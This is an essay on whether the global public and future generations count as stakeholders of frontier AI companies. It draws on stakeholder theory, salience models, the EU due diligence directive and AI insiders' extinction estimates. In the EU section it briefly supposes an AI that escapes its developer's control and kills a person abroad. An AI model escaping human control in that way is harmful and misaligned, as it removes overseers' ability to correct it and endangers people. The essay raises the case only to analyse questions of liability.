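# Who counts as a stakeholder when AI risk falls on everyone, including future people

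## What is a stakeholder, and why is a risk to everyone a hard case?

Stakeholder theory, in management and business ethics, is about the people a company should take into account besides its shareholders. Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) gives the best-known definition of a stakeholder: any group or individual who can affect, or is affected by, an organization's pursuit of its objectives. For an ordinary company, the list of stakeholders can be long, but it is limited. It includes employees, customers, suppliers, lenders, the town around the factory, and perhaps a regulator or a campaign group.

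For a company that builds advanced AI, the list of stakeholders may have no end. Some leaders and employees of frontier AI companies (the ones that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) think their technology might kill everyone. If they are right, the risk falls on the global public (everyone now alive) and on future people (everyone who might be born later). Most of them will never work for such a company or buy anything from it. Freeman's definition appears to give all of them a stake, but it is much less clear whether that stake could ever change what the company decides.

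### Where the word came from

The business sense of "stakeholder" comes from the Stanford Research Institute, a California organization that advised companies on planning. In *Spanning the Gap*, Slinger credits the word to Marion Doscher, a staff writer there, and says the idea went into a planning report that circulated among business subscribers in 1963. Freeman describes the 1963 document as an internal memorandum. Either way, the planners wanted to broaden the view that managers had to respond only to stockholders.

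Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, called the notion that corporations had "sacrosanct and inviolable" obligations to their stockholders "gospel". Under this notion, managers had to justify every action by whether it furthered the interests of the corporation and its stockholders, usually measured by the stock price or earnings per share.

SRI's correction was modest. Its planners defined stakeholders as the groups without whose support the organization would cease to exist, and they listed shareowners, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and society. Their reasons were practical rather than moral. Executives who did not understand what these groups wanted would set objectives that the groups would not support, and the firm would fail. "Society" looks odd on this list, and Freeman later asked whether a privately owned specialty steel firm needs society to survive.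 If survival is the test, the general public has a weak claim to be on the list.

Freeman's book opens with a harassed executive, Bob Collingwood, a composite of managers Freeman had talked to. Collingwood runs the American arm of a multinational, and sales are down 15 percent. His diary for the next two weeks includes a state hearing on a bill about moving plants, a talk to consumer organizations, a demonstration against air pollution from one of his factories, a trip to Washington about new regulations, and a union negotiation. Freeman argues that Collingwood works from an outdated picture of the firm, in which a manager has to satisfy owners, employees, suppliers and customers and can treat everybody else as a distraction. Freeman's new picture adds governments, competitors, consumer advocates, environmentalists, special interest groups and the media.

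There is a tension in this that matters a good deal for AI. The definition has two halves, "can affect" and "is affected by", and either half is enough. But when Freeman goes on to give examples in the preface, the list finishes with "other groups who can help or hurt the corporation". That covers only the first half. Everyone in Collingwood's diary got there by having a vote, a picket line, a contract or a law. A person whom the company harms, and who can do nothing in return, meets the definition and would never appear in the diary. (Other definitions leave such a person out altogether: in a later restatement that Freeman co-wrote, Phillips, Barney and colleagues, in *Stakeholder Theory*, speak of groups on whom the firm depends.)

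### Three uses of the theory

By the 1990s scholars were using the word "stakeholder" for quite different purposes, often without noticing. In 1995 Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston sorted the literature into three uses, which Jones, Felps and Bigley restate as questions. The descriptive use is about how firms actually relate to their stakeholders. The instrumental use is about what happens if firms relate to them in certain ways, such as whether profits rise. The normative use is about how firms should relate to them.

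If families live downwind of a chemical plant, a descriptive researcher finds out whether the plant's managers consult them before changing a process. An instrumental researcher compares lawsuits, delays and earnings at plants that consult families and plants that don't. Someone making a normative argument tries to show that the company does or doesn't owe the families clean air, and the argument has to hold even if the families never find out what they are breathing. It could easily turn out that managers rarely consult families and that consulting doesn't pay, but that they ought to do it anyway.

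Donaldson and Preston held that the normative use of stakeholder theory supports its descriptive and instrumental uses. Phillips and colleagues quote their description of the theory as "fundamentally normative". They add that the place of ethics in the theory has been hotly debated ever since, and that some management scholars want to keep moral claims out of empirical research.

Managers at most companies can leave that debate to academics, because the instrumental and moral advice largely agree: a company that treats its workers and customers decently will keep them. This agreement depends on the other party having something to withhold. The instrumental advice gives a manager no reason to care about someone who will never be a worker, customer, voter or litigant, so any case for that person has to be moral or legal.

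The rival theory, shareholder theory, is also a moral one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate* summarizes it as the view that managers primarily have a duty to maximize shareholders' returns, while stakeholder theory holds that they must balance those returns against other people's interests, even when returns suffer. In practice, shareholder theory has an advantage. Phillips and colleagues report an argument by two legal and ethical scholars, Rönnegard and Smith, that it may hardly matter whether the law requires managers to put shareholders first, because the belief that they should is so widespread that it shapes how companies evaluate managers and how they pay them, through stock grants and options. Even a manager who believes the company owes something to strangers still has a financial incentive to put shareholders first.

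### Attention and weight

People often confuse stakeholder identification, the question of who has a stake in a company, with salience, the degree to which managers give priority to one stakeholder's claim over others. A supplier with an aggressive lawyer may get a meeting this afternoon while a family whose well the company has polluted waits for years, even though the family has no less at stake. Freeman and Reed saw something similar among executives, who readily accepted that employees, suppliers and customers had a stake in the corporation but often resisted including groups that opposed it.

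A company can survey people and quote them in its annual report without letting their interests affect its decisions. A party's interest has *real weight* if a change in that interest could change what the company decides. A party has *token weight* if the company names it or hears it, but the party's interest could not change the decision.

Suppose a furniture maker plans to switch to a cheaper glue. A retailer that buys a third of its output objects that the new glue smells, so the furniture maker keeps the old one. The retailer's objection had real weight, because the switch would have gone ahead without it. Now suppose a company signs a contract to sell its warehouse and then holds a listening session for the town. Staff take careful notes and publish a summary, but the town's views have only token weight, because the warehouse will close whether the town stands to lose 20 jobs or 400.

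An interest has real weight if changing it, with everything else fixed, could change the decision. It can have real weight and still lose. If the cheap glue had saved enough money, the furniture maker might have accepted the retailer's anger. An interest can also have weight when the people who hold it take no part in the decision, which matters for people who cannot speak for themselves. If an insurer charges the chemical plant more for every household downwind, and the plant fits a filter to lower the premium, those households have changed the plant's decision even though nobody there has met them.

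Conversely, including a group in decisions proves little about its weight. In 1975 the management scholar William Dill saw a move from stakeholder "influence" towards stakeholder "participation", with outside groups taking an active part in management decisions. Freeman and Reed were more sceptical. They noted that some public utilities had made good use of stakeholder advisory groups in setting rates, but did not think bringing groups in was always the right strategy, and called the practice "co-optation through participation". An advisory group can have either kind of weight, and an outsider can't tell which just from the fact that the group exists.

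### What AI company insiders say about extinction

In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that he said he hated the term and gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that covers more than extinction.

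A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), gave a narrower figure. His colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned in public and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

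Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the foundations of AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites his estimate alongside Hubinger's.

These numbers are estimates rather than measurements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. They also cover different things. Hubinger's has a ten-year limit, while Amodei's has none. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. The same article reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the probability of doom at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says that any figure is a wild guess and that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Such wide disagreement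 is a reason to be wary of relying on any one estimate.

We don't need an exact probability to decide who has a stake. Even a hundredth of Hubinger's figure would still be a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI killing every person alive within a decade. Few industries have senior staff who say anything comparable about what their own employer is trying to build.

### Why this strains the theory

The families downwind of the chemical plant can picket it, sue its owners, complain to a government that has power over it, or move. People facing an AI catastrophe on the scale Hubinger has in mind would lack most of these options. They could not escape by moving, and many of them live in countries where the company has no office and pays no tax, so their governments may have little power over it. Afterwards, there might be no survivors to sue the company or learn from the mistake.

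In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Risk factors are things that could hurt shareholders' investments, so Anthropic described the risks in terms of harm to its business. It warned, for example, that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could bring safety incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation and "could adversely affect our business".

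Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to the rest of us. The description is fair, but the criticism is a bit unfair because securities law requires companies to tell prospective shareholders what could cost them money. The slant is therefore no evidence that Anthropic's managers ignore everyone else. In a letter in the same filing, the founders wrote that they started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The warnings to investors and the founders' letter both mention the public, but on the definitions above, that is not enough to give the public real weight.

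### Five people

"Everyone" is too large a group to reason about, so it helps to pick five people from it and ask the same questions about each.

An *investor* in a frontier AI company has a prospectus written for her and can sell her shares if she dislikes what the managers do. An *employee* who trains the company's models can object internally, refuse a task, or quit and tell the newspapers why, as Coxon did. A *paying user* can cancel his subscription, though this has little effect unless many others do the same.

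A *farmer abroad* has never used AI and has no plans to. She has no contract with the company, and her government has no authority over it. She is an involuntary risk-bearer, someone put at risk by the activities of a company they never chose to deal with. In the worst case, she dies along with the investor, but she never had the investor's chance of a return.

The last of the five is a *child born in 2090*. No one can ask the child anything, and the child's grandparents may still be at school. The child has nothing to sell, cancel or refuse, and will be born only if no catastrophe prevents it. Under Freeman's definition, the investor, the employee and the user qualify both because they affect the company and because it affects them. The farmer qualifies only because the company affects her. Whether the child qualifies on the same ground depends on whether a company can affect someone who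 does not exist yet.

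## Does a definition that includes everyone still say anything?

Whether a farmer abroad has a stake in a frontier AI company depends on which of the hundreds of definitions of "stakeholder" you use. Freeman's, the standard broad definition, includes anyone who "can affect" or "is affected by" the achievement of an organization's objectives. Most rival definitions try to narrow that group, and they exclude different people.

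### Ways to shorten the list

In 1983, Freeman and Reed offered both a broad and a narrow definition of a stakeholder. The broad one was nearly the same as the one in Freeman's book a year later and included protest groups, trade associations and competitors. The narrow one included any identifiable group or individual on which the organization depends for its continued survival, such as employees, certain suppliers and key government agencies. A manager planning strategy can't rely on the narrow definition alone, because a protest group can wreck a plan even if the firm doesn't depend on that group to survive.

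Both versions contain the word "identifiable", which is easy to skip over. For a child born in 2090 it could be decisive, since nobody today can say who that child will be. (Whether "people born in 2090" is an identifiable group is less clear.)

Other scholars based their definitions on contracts. In 1987 Bradford Cornell and Alan Shapiro, who worked on corporate finance, treated stakeholders as people with claims on the firm. These claims can be explicit, like a wage agreement, or implicit, like a customer's expectation that a software company will keep supporting what it sold. Cornell and Shapiro cared about implicit claims because they affect a firm's finances. Customers pay less for a product if they doubt the seller will be around to fix it.

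In 1992, Charles Hill and Thomas Jones replaced the contract with the looser idea of an exchange. They argued that a stakeholder has a legitimate claim on a firm because it has supplied the firm with something and expects something back. They counted even the general public, because taxpayers pay for the roads and courts that a firm uses and expect in return that the firm will not make their lives worse. Robert Phillips later based a theory of fairness on a similar idea of contribution.

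Max Clarkson, who ran a centre for business ethics at the University of Toronto, based his definition on the idea that a stake is something you can lose. In a 1994 conference paper he divided stakeholders into voluntary ones, who bear risk because they have put money, work or something else of value into a firm, and involuntary ones, who bear risk because of what the firm does. "Without the element of risk there is no stake", he wrote. This narrows Freeman's definition in the opposite direction from the survival test. It excludes a newspaper columnist who can hurt the company but loses nothing if it fails, and includes a powerless family next to the chemical plant.

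Clarkson's two groups bear different kinds of risk. *Stakeholder Risk as Experienced by Non-Shareholder Stakeholders*, an ethical analysis, separates shareholders from everyone else by the nature of their risks, how aware they are of them, how well they can avoid them, and whether they can get compensation. An investor in an AI company does much better than the farmer on all four.

In 1997 Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood explained why the field had split between narrow and broad definitions of a stakeholder. Some people favour narrow definitions because managers have limited time, money and patience. Others favour broad ones because companies can affect, and be affected by, almost anyone. Both points are true, which is presumably why neither kind of definition has prevailed.

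### Four definitions and five people

The table applies four of these definitions to the investor, the employee, the paying user, the farmer abroad and the child born in 2090.

| | Freeman: affects the company, or the company affects them | Freeman and Reed's narrow sense: the company needs them to survive | Hill and Jones: gives something and expects something back | Clarkson: has something at risk |
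|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Yes, both ways | Yes, as one of many investors | Yes: money for returns | Yes, voluntarily |
| Employee | Yes, both ways | Yes, as part of the workforce | Yes: work for pay | Yes, voluntarily |
| Paying user | Yes, both ways | Yes, as one of many customers | Yes: fees for a service | Yes, voluntarily |
| Farmer abroad | Yes, but only because the company affects her | No | No | Yes, involuntarily |
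| Child born in 2090 | Only if a company can affect someone who does not exist yet | No | No | Only if someone who does not exist yet can be at risk |

The survival test applies to groups, since the company could lose any single investor, employee or user and carry on. The farmer doesn't pass it as a member of "the public", even though an AI company cannot survive if the public turns against it. The public that can close the company down is the one whose government has power over it, and her government has none. She isn't one of Hill and Jones's taxpayers either, because she pays her taxes in another country.

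Clarkson's labels also apply better to risks than to people. The investor volunteered to risk her money but not to risk dying in an AI catastrophe, and selling her shares does nothing to reduce her chance of dying in one. She, the employee and the user all face that risk in the same position as the farmer, except that the employee can stop contributing to it.

Only Freeman's and Clarkson's definitions include the farmer, and none clearly includes the child. Whether the child counts depends on what it means to affect or endanger someone, which a definition of "stakeholder" can't settle.

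### The complaint that it guides no one

The philosopher Elaine Sternberg thought broad definitions of "stakeholder" were absurd. In a 1997 article on the defects of stakeholder theory, she argued that if a stakeholder is anyone who affects a business or is affected by it, almost everything qualifies, including terrorists, plants and generations not yet born. She wrote that an organization accountable to everyone is accountable to no one. Managers told to balance all these interests cannot tell whether they have done it well, and can defend almost any decision as a service to somebody.

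Orts and Strudler (2009), in *Putting a Stake in Stakeholder Theory*, trace the theory's appeal to two promises, that it will help managers treat people fairly and efficiently and that it will help determine how far a firm's moral responsibilities extend beyond making money. A list that includes everyone helps little with either. A manager can't use it to decide whom to see first, and it sets no limit on the firm's responsibilities because it excludes no one.

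The usual reply is that the definition is only the first step. Mitchell, Agle and Wood started with a broad definition to avoid excluding anyone by accident, and left the sorting for later. A hospital does much the same when it admits everyone who walks in and then decides who needs a doctor most urgently. But the reply depends on how the sorting is done. If the hospital sorted patients by how much trouble they could cause, admitting everyone would do little for the quiet ones.

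A better reply, at least for AI, is that Sternberg's complaint applies to only one of the two reasons a list of stakeholders gets long. The definition of "affect" may be loose, or the company's work may put many people at risk of serious harm. A bakery affects everyone in the loose sense, because buying flour nudges the price of wheat, which reaches the farmer abroad. If the definition requires a serious harm with a probability worth worrying about, the bakery's list shrinks to its staff, its customers and a few neighbours. Anthropic's list doesn't shrink at all under the same requirement, taking Hubinger's estimate at face value, because of what the company is building. The definition is therefore still informative about the company, since very few businesses have everyone on earth as a stakeholder under the stricter wording.

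A definition based on risk makes the list depend on a disputed estimate, which gives a good deal of power to whoever makes the estimate. If a sceptic like Yann LeCun is right, the farmer has less at stake, though perhaps still more than in a change in the wheat price. And the companies hold much of the evidence about the risk.

In an earlier article, from 2002, Orts and Strudler argued that stakeholder theory suits the people who take part in a business or deal with it, but runs into trouble with matters such as the natural environment, for which managers need other moral principles. On this view, the company can leave the farmer off its list of stakeholders, because it shouldn't endanger strangers whatever we call them. I think this is the strongest case for a narrow definition, and it may well be correct as moral philosophy. But it assumes that managers will consider those other principles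 anyway, and in practice companies often use the term "stakeholder" to decide whom to consult.

### Why nobody has settled it

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of "stakeholder." Miles's *Stakeholder Theory Classification* (2017) reviewed 593 different definitions and concluded that the term is an essentially contested concept. The philosopher W. B. Gallie coined that phrase in 1956 for ideas such as democracy and art, whose proper meaning people can dispute endlessly without being confused. Such concepts are complicated and open to revision, and applying them expresses approval, so people who disagree about what makes a state democratic are arguing about which states deserve credit. Miles recommends debating the boundaries of the concept, because a single universal definition won't end the dispute.

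The 593 definitions don't prove the point by themselves, since academics can produce hundreds through carelessness and many presumably differ by only a word or two. Better evidence is that the disputes follow real conflicts of interest. The survival test and Clarkson's test classify the farmer differently, and the farmer stands to gain if Clarkson's is adopted. Even the theory's leading figures don't claim to have fixed its limits. Phillips and colleagues, including Freeman, list six attempts to define the theory's parameters, three of them by members of their own group, and admit that none has been universally accepted.

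In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) set out to map the stakeholders of AI supply chains, the networks of companies that supply one another with data, models and computing power. They start with Freeman's definition but warn, borrowing an earlier writer's phrase, against a category big enough to hold all the world's misery. They limit stakeholders to actors with "something at risk".

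Read literally, that definition is close to Clarkson's test and would include the farmer. But she has none of the six roles that Hopkins and colleagues map: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, companies that put AI in front of users, and users and consumers. Their introduction mentions that these supply chains can bring "significant, even existential, risk to others", but they set aside threats to public safety to concentrate on everyday harms and how people get them put right. That scope is reasonable for a study whose worked example is health care, but it shows how easily someone who meets the definition can be left off the list drawn up under it.

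### The European Union changes its mind

A definition matters most when a law attaches duties to it. The EU's corporate sustainability due diligence directive, adopted in 2024, will require large companies to look for human rights and environmental harms in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and business partners, and then prevent or repair them. Companies must consult stakeholders while doing so, so the drafters had to define who counts as one.

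EU lawmakers' first definition was broad. The April 2025 text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, lists employees, trade unions, consumers, and any other person, group or body with rights or interests that "are or could be affected" by what the company makes and does. It also names national human rights and environmental institutions, and civil society organizations that work to protect the environment. Apart from these named bodies, the list roughly matches the half of Freeman's definition that covers those affected by the company, and leaves out the half that covers those who can affect it.

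The EU's 2025 "stop the clock" amendment postponed the directive's deadlines, and its 2026 amendment rewrote the definition of a stakeholder. EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the version in force since 18 March 2026, defines stakeholders as workers in the company, its subsidiaries and its business partners, their unions and representatives, any person or community with rights or interests that "are or could be directly affected", and the legitimate representatives of those people or communities. Preferred by Nature's *Breakdown* (2025), a technical brief on the political deal behind the change, notes that the definition no longer explicitly mentions consumers, the human rights and environmental institutions, or environmental groups. A consumer injured by a product presumably still counts as an individual directly affected by it, but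 an environmental group now has to show that it legitimately represents someone who is directly affected.

The lawmakers' reason was the one Mitchell, Agle and Wood gave for narrow definitions in general. In the preamble to the amending law, also on EUR-Lex, they explain that they wanted to reduce burdens on companies and make engagement with stakeholders more proportionate. They also reduced the number of occasions when companies must consult. Companies still have to consult when they identify harms, draw up plans to deal with them, and design remedies. They no longer have to when they choose indicators for monitoring progress or, as Preferred by Nature notes, when they decide whether to suspend or end a relationship with a business partner. The last change is a loss for anyone who wants stakeholders' views to carry real weight, because the company is making an actual choice at that point.

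The answer now depends on the word "directly", which the directive's list of definitions does not define. The preamble's examples are people living near a polluting plant and indigenous people whose land a business partner takes over or uses. Both involve a place and a physical neighbour. Suppose a company's AI escapes its control and kills the farmer. Her family's lawyer could say that the product affected her about as directly as anything can. Suppose instead that a criminal steals the model and uses it to design a virus that kills her. The company's lawyer would say that it was the criminal who directly affected her. Even if her family wins that argument, the preamble says a person must also have a link to the particular stage of the process for which the company is consulting.

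The directive's account of severity fits an AI catastrophe much better than its account of stakeholders does. A severe harm is one that is especially significant, for example because of its scale, its irreversibility or its danger to human life. The number of people it may affect also counts. Extinction is the extreme case on all of these measures. But a company assesses severity only for the kinds of harm the directive covers, chiefly abuses of listed human rights and breaches of listed environmental rules. Neither version of the stakeholder definition includes the child born in 2090, except perhaps under the words "could be".

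Few companies will have to apply any of this soon. The directive's main duties start in July 2029. It covers a company based outside the EU if the company or its group has turnover of more than €1.5 billion within the EU in two consecutive years, with a separate test for franchising and licensing businesses. Member states seem free to require wider consultation in their own laws, since the article on consultation is not among those they must copy without additions.

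How the EU narrowed the definition is also in dispute. According to ClientEarth's *CSDDD after Omnibus I*, the European Ombudswoman found maladministration in November 2025 in how the Commission prepared the changes. ClientEarth says the Commission carried out no impact assessment and met mostly with certain industry lobbies instead of consulting the relevant stakeholders. If that is accurate, the Commission left those stakeholders out of the decision about who counts as one. There is reason to read the account with some care, though, because ClientEarth is an environmental law group and the new definition no longer names such organizations.

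### Nature, the unborn and the risk manager

Standards for company reports define stakeholders more broadly. In its 2021 foundation standard, the Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards many companies use to report their social and environmental effects, gave future generations as an example of stakeholders who cannot voice their views. The first version of the EU's reporting standards, from 2023, let companies treat nature as a "silent stakeholder", represented by ecological data. A broad definition demands less of companies here because these standards govern what they disclose. A company could discuss a child born in 2090 at length in its annual report without changing the model it trains.

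Risk management standards bear more directly on decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two definitions of risk used by the International Organization for Standardization. Its general standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while its guide for safety standards defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. If the objectives are the company's own, harm to the farmer counts under the first definition only when it affects those objectives, whereas it counts directly under the second. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition because they think it suits frontier AI better.

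They also observe that ISO's existing guidance on AI risk, including ISO/IEC 23894, deals mainly with narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task. The difference matters during planning, the first stage of the process, when a company decides which stakeholders to engage and how much risk is acceptable. With a tool for screening job applicants, the company can start from the intended use and identify most of the people affected: applicants, recruiters, and perhaps the applicants' current employers. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, because its uses depend on what millions of people ask of it. The farmer is not part of any intended use, so the company would identify her only if it worked through how its model might be misused or get out of control. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

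## Which stakeholders do managers attend to?

Even if an AI company listed the farmer abroad as a stakeholder, its managers might never think about her. The best-known account of which stakeholders managers attend to is *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997). It describes how managers behave rather than how they should, so managers may be wrong to ignore a claim even when the theory can explain why they do.

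By March 2019 the article had more than 12,600 citations on Google Scholar, according to *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019), a review of two decades of research on the model.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

In the model, a manager's attention depends on three attributes of a stakeholder.

*Power* is the ability to impose your will on the firm. Mitchell and colleagues use the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's three kinds of power. Coercive power works through force, threats or lawsuits. Utilitarian power works through giving or withholding resources such as money and labour. Normative power works through symbols such as prestige and shame.

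*Legitimacy* is the general perception that a claim, or the person making it, is proper by the norms of the society.

*Urgency* requires both time sensitivity and criticality. Time sensitivity is the degree to which the stakeholder finds delay unacceptable, and criticality is how much the claim matters to the stakeholder. If the chemical plant has polluted a family's well, the family's claim has both. A parade organizer who wants the plant's gates repainted by Saturday has a deadline but little at stake. A young worker's pension matters a great deal to her, but she can wait for an answer.

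If each attribute is either present or absent, there are eight combinations. Someone with none of the three isn't a stakeholder in this model, which leaves seven classes. The table gives an example of each at the chemical plant.

| Class | Attributes that managers perceive | Predicted attention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive | Power, legitimacy, urgency | High | A regulator threatening to close the plant this week |
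| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | Moderate | A bank that lent the plant money and has no complaint |
| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Moderate | A saboteur who has got into the control room |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Moderate | The family with the polluted well and no lawyer |
| Dormant | Power | Low | A hacker who has the plant's passwords and no plans for them |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | A local school that would like a donation |
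| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A stranger who shouts at the gate every morning |

The central proposition is that salience rises with the number of attributes managers perceive. If the family with the polluted well has a rich uncle who would pay for a lawsuit, they have power, but it won't get them a meeting until the managers hear about him. Stakeholders can also gain and lose attributes. Khurram and colleagues note that press coverage can make a claim urgent overnight.

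The saboteur and the family each have two attributes, so the model predicts that managers will give both moderate attention. That is quite plausible as a guess about how a plant manager would behave, though it would be a bizarre moral ranking.

### An oil spill and a picketer

One of Mitchell and colleagues' examples is closely relevant to AI. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Local residents, marine mammals and birds had legitimate and urgent claims on Exxon but almost no power over it, which made them dependent stakeholders. They got the company's attention only because Alaska's state government and the courts, which had that power, took up their claims. So powerless stakeholders can become highly salient if someone powerful adopts their cause.

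This can work across borders too. Khurram and colleagues describe Jeurissen's 2004 study of IHC-Caland, a Dutch company with operations in Burma. People in Burma presumably had little influence over the company, but campaign groups pressed the Dutch financial institutions that funded it about those operations. The institutions already had power and legitimacy, and the campaign gave them an urgent claim as well.

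The other example is a lone picketer outside a chemical company, who carries a sign blaming the company for the coming end of the world. His claim is urgent, but he has neither power nor legitimacy. The managers may find him irritating, but they largely ignore his claim.

In 1997 the picketer's sign was presumably a safe example of a claim no manager would take seriously. Hubinger's 2026 estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade is a more careful version of that claim, from someone managers can't dismiss as a crank. Khurram and colleagues report that Eesley and Lenox, in 2006, separated the legitimacy of a claim from the legitimacy of the claimant, and that Santana, in 2012, added the legitimacy of the claimant's behaviour. These distinctions are useful because a manager who judges only the claimant could dismiss a sound warning from a picketer.

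The picketer example also shows a gap in the list of attributes, since none of the three concerns whether a claim is true. If the company's chemicals really were about to end the world, the picketer would be no more salient to managers until someone they respected agreed with him.

### Where the public and future people fall

"The global public" includes regulators and billionaires, so it doesn't fit into one class. The farmer abroad is a better test. She has no power over the company, but most people would accept that she has a legitimate claim not to be killed by its product. Urgency is harder to judge because both of its parts depend on the stakeholder's own attitude. If she has never heard of frontier AI, she doesn't find any delay unacceptable and attaches no importance to a claim she doesn't know she has. A conscientious manager could judge the urgency on her behalf, which would make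 her a dependent stakeholder, like the residents of Prince William Sound. A manager who waited for her to complain would see only legitimacy and put her in the same class as the school that would like a donation.

The farmer might gain power by joining with others. According to Khurram and colleagues, Ali proposed in 2017 that "organization" should count as an extra attribute, because managers may not regard a group with a legitimate claim as a stakeholder until it has a collective voice. Billions of people share the farmer's interest in surviving, but they are extremely hard to organize.

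Employees without power can form a union, and residents can find a lawyer, but a child born in 2090 can't organize and will have no power until long after the company has made its decision. The child may also fail the test of time sensitivity. The child isn't pressing for an answer in 2026, so a manager with a product launch that week will naturally feel that the claim can wait.

That feeling could be badly mistaken. If the danger falls within the next decade, as Hubinger's estimate implies, the company has to act within the decade to help the child. The child faces the same deadline as the farmer but cannot press for action. On the strict wording, the child therefore has legitimacy at most, and even that depends on whether someone who may never exist can have a claim. Managers feel no pressure to deal with a stakeholder who has only legitimacy, so any attention they give is a kind of charity.

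In 2004 Driscoll and Starik suggested adding proximity as an attribute, arguing that managers attend more to stakeholders who are near rather than far, short-term rather than long-term, and actual rather than potential. The farmer is far away, and the child is both long-term and potential, so adding proximity would lower the child's priority further. Khurram and colleagues say that nobody had yet tested how proximity relates to salience, so this is only a plausible guess about managers.

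### What the tests found

The first big test was a survey of the chief executives of 80 large American firms. *Who matters to CEOs?* (Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld, 1999) found strong support for the link between the three attributes and salience. Two of the three researchers had designed the model, so independent tests matter. *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance* (Burton and Goldsby, 2005) essentially repeated the study with managers of small businesses and matched only some of the original results.

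Agle and colleagues also tested whether a chief executive's values change how stakeholders' attributes relate to their salience. They measured seven values, some self-regarding and some other-regarding, and by Khurram and colleagues' account, the values made no difference. This gives little reason to hope that a caring chief executive will notice stakeholders who lack power. The evidence is mixed, though. Gifford's 2010 case studies of shareholders suggested that managers' values do matter, and Jones, Felps and Bigley proposed in 2007 that moral legitimacy counts for more in companies with an other-regarding culture, while power counts for more in self-regarding ones. Several AI companies say their mission is to benefit humanity, so on that view it matters a lot whether this description is accurate.

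Khurram and colleagues found 13 studies that tested the model at a single point in time and 14 that looked at changes over time. The first 13, which used surveys, interviews and archives, mostly support the model. The studies of change are weaker. The three reviewers found only one that tested statistically how attributes and salience move together, and two of them had written it.

The surveys have a problem too, because the same person supplies both halves of the correlation, and some of it may come from that person's wish to be consistent. In *Stakeholder salience in corporate environmental strategy*, for example, Fernández Gago and Nieto Antolín (2004) asked environmental managers at 277 Spanish manufacturers to judge both stakeholders' attributes (power, legitimacy and urgency) and their salience. A manager who already gives a union a lot of time is unlikely to call its claims illegitimate.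 Archival studies avoid part of this problem, and their results are similar. Eesley and Lenox found that the attributes were important drivers of salience, and David, Bloom and Hillman (2007) found that managers were more likely to settle with shareholders who had all three.

Researchers disagree about which attribute matters most. Agle and colleagues found that urgency was one of the best predictors of salience. In a 2007 comparison of cases based on interviews and documents, Parent and Deephouse ranked power first, then urgency, then legitimacy, and found that utilitarian power had the largest effect. Yang, Wang and Jin also found power most important in 2014. If power does matter most, simply counting attributes overstates the farmer's chances, because she lacks power.

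Salience measures attention, and managers can attend to a claim while giving it only token weight. In a 2007 survey by Mattingly, firms cooperated more with stakeholders who had power and legitimacy, but communicated with those who had urgency. A firm might therefore reply politely to someone with an urgent claim and no power, but not change its plans.

We can learn little from this research about people whom managers never think of, because a questionnaire only covers groups that somebody thought to put on it. In 2001 Harvey and Schaefer found that stakeholders are less likely to make claims on a company if its managers don't see them as having the attributes, and the company could easily take their silence to mean that they don't mind.

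### A theory of managers' blind spots

An obvious problem with the model is that it treats managers' view of who matters as the truth. Tashman and Raelin (2013), in *Who and What Really Matters to the Firm*, argue that managers can miss stakeholders who should matter, either because they have limited time and capacity to process information or out of opportunism, such as when noticing the polluted well would cost a manager her bonus. They propose that the views of other organizations and of society should also help determine a stakeholder's salience to the firm, and that dialogue with stakeholders would correct some of the managers' errors. This would help the farmer if someone else spoke up for her, but it would help the child less because the child cannot take part in a dialogue.

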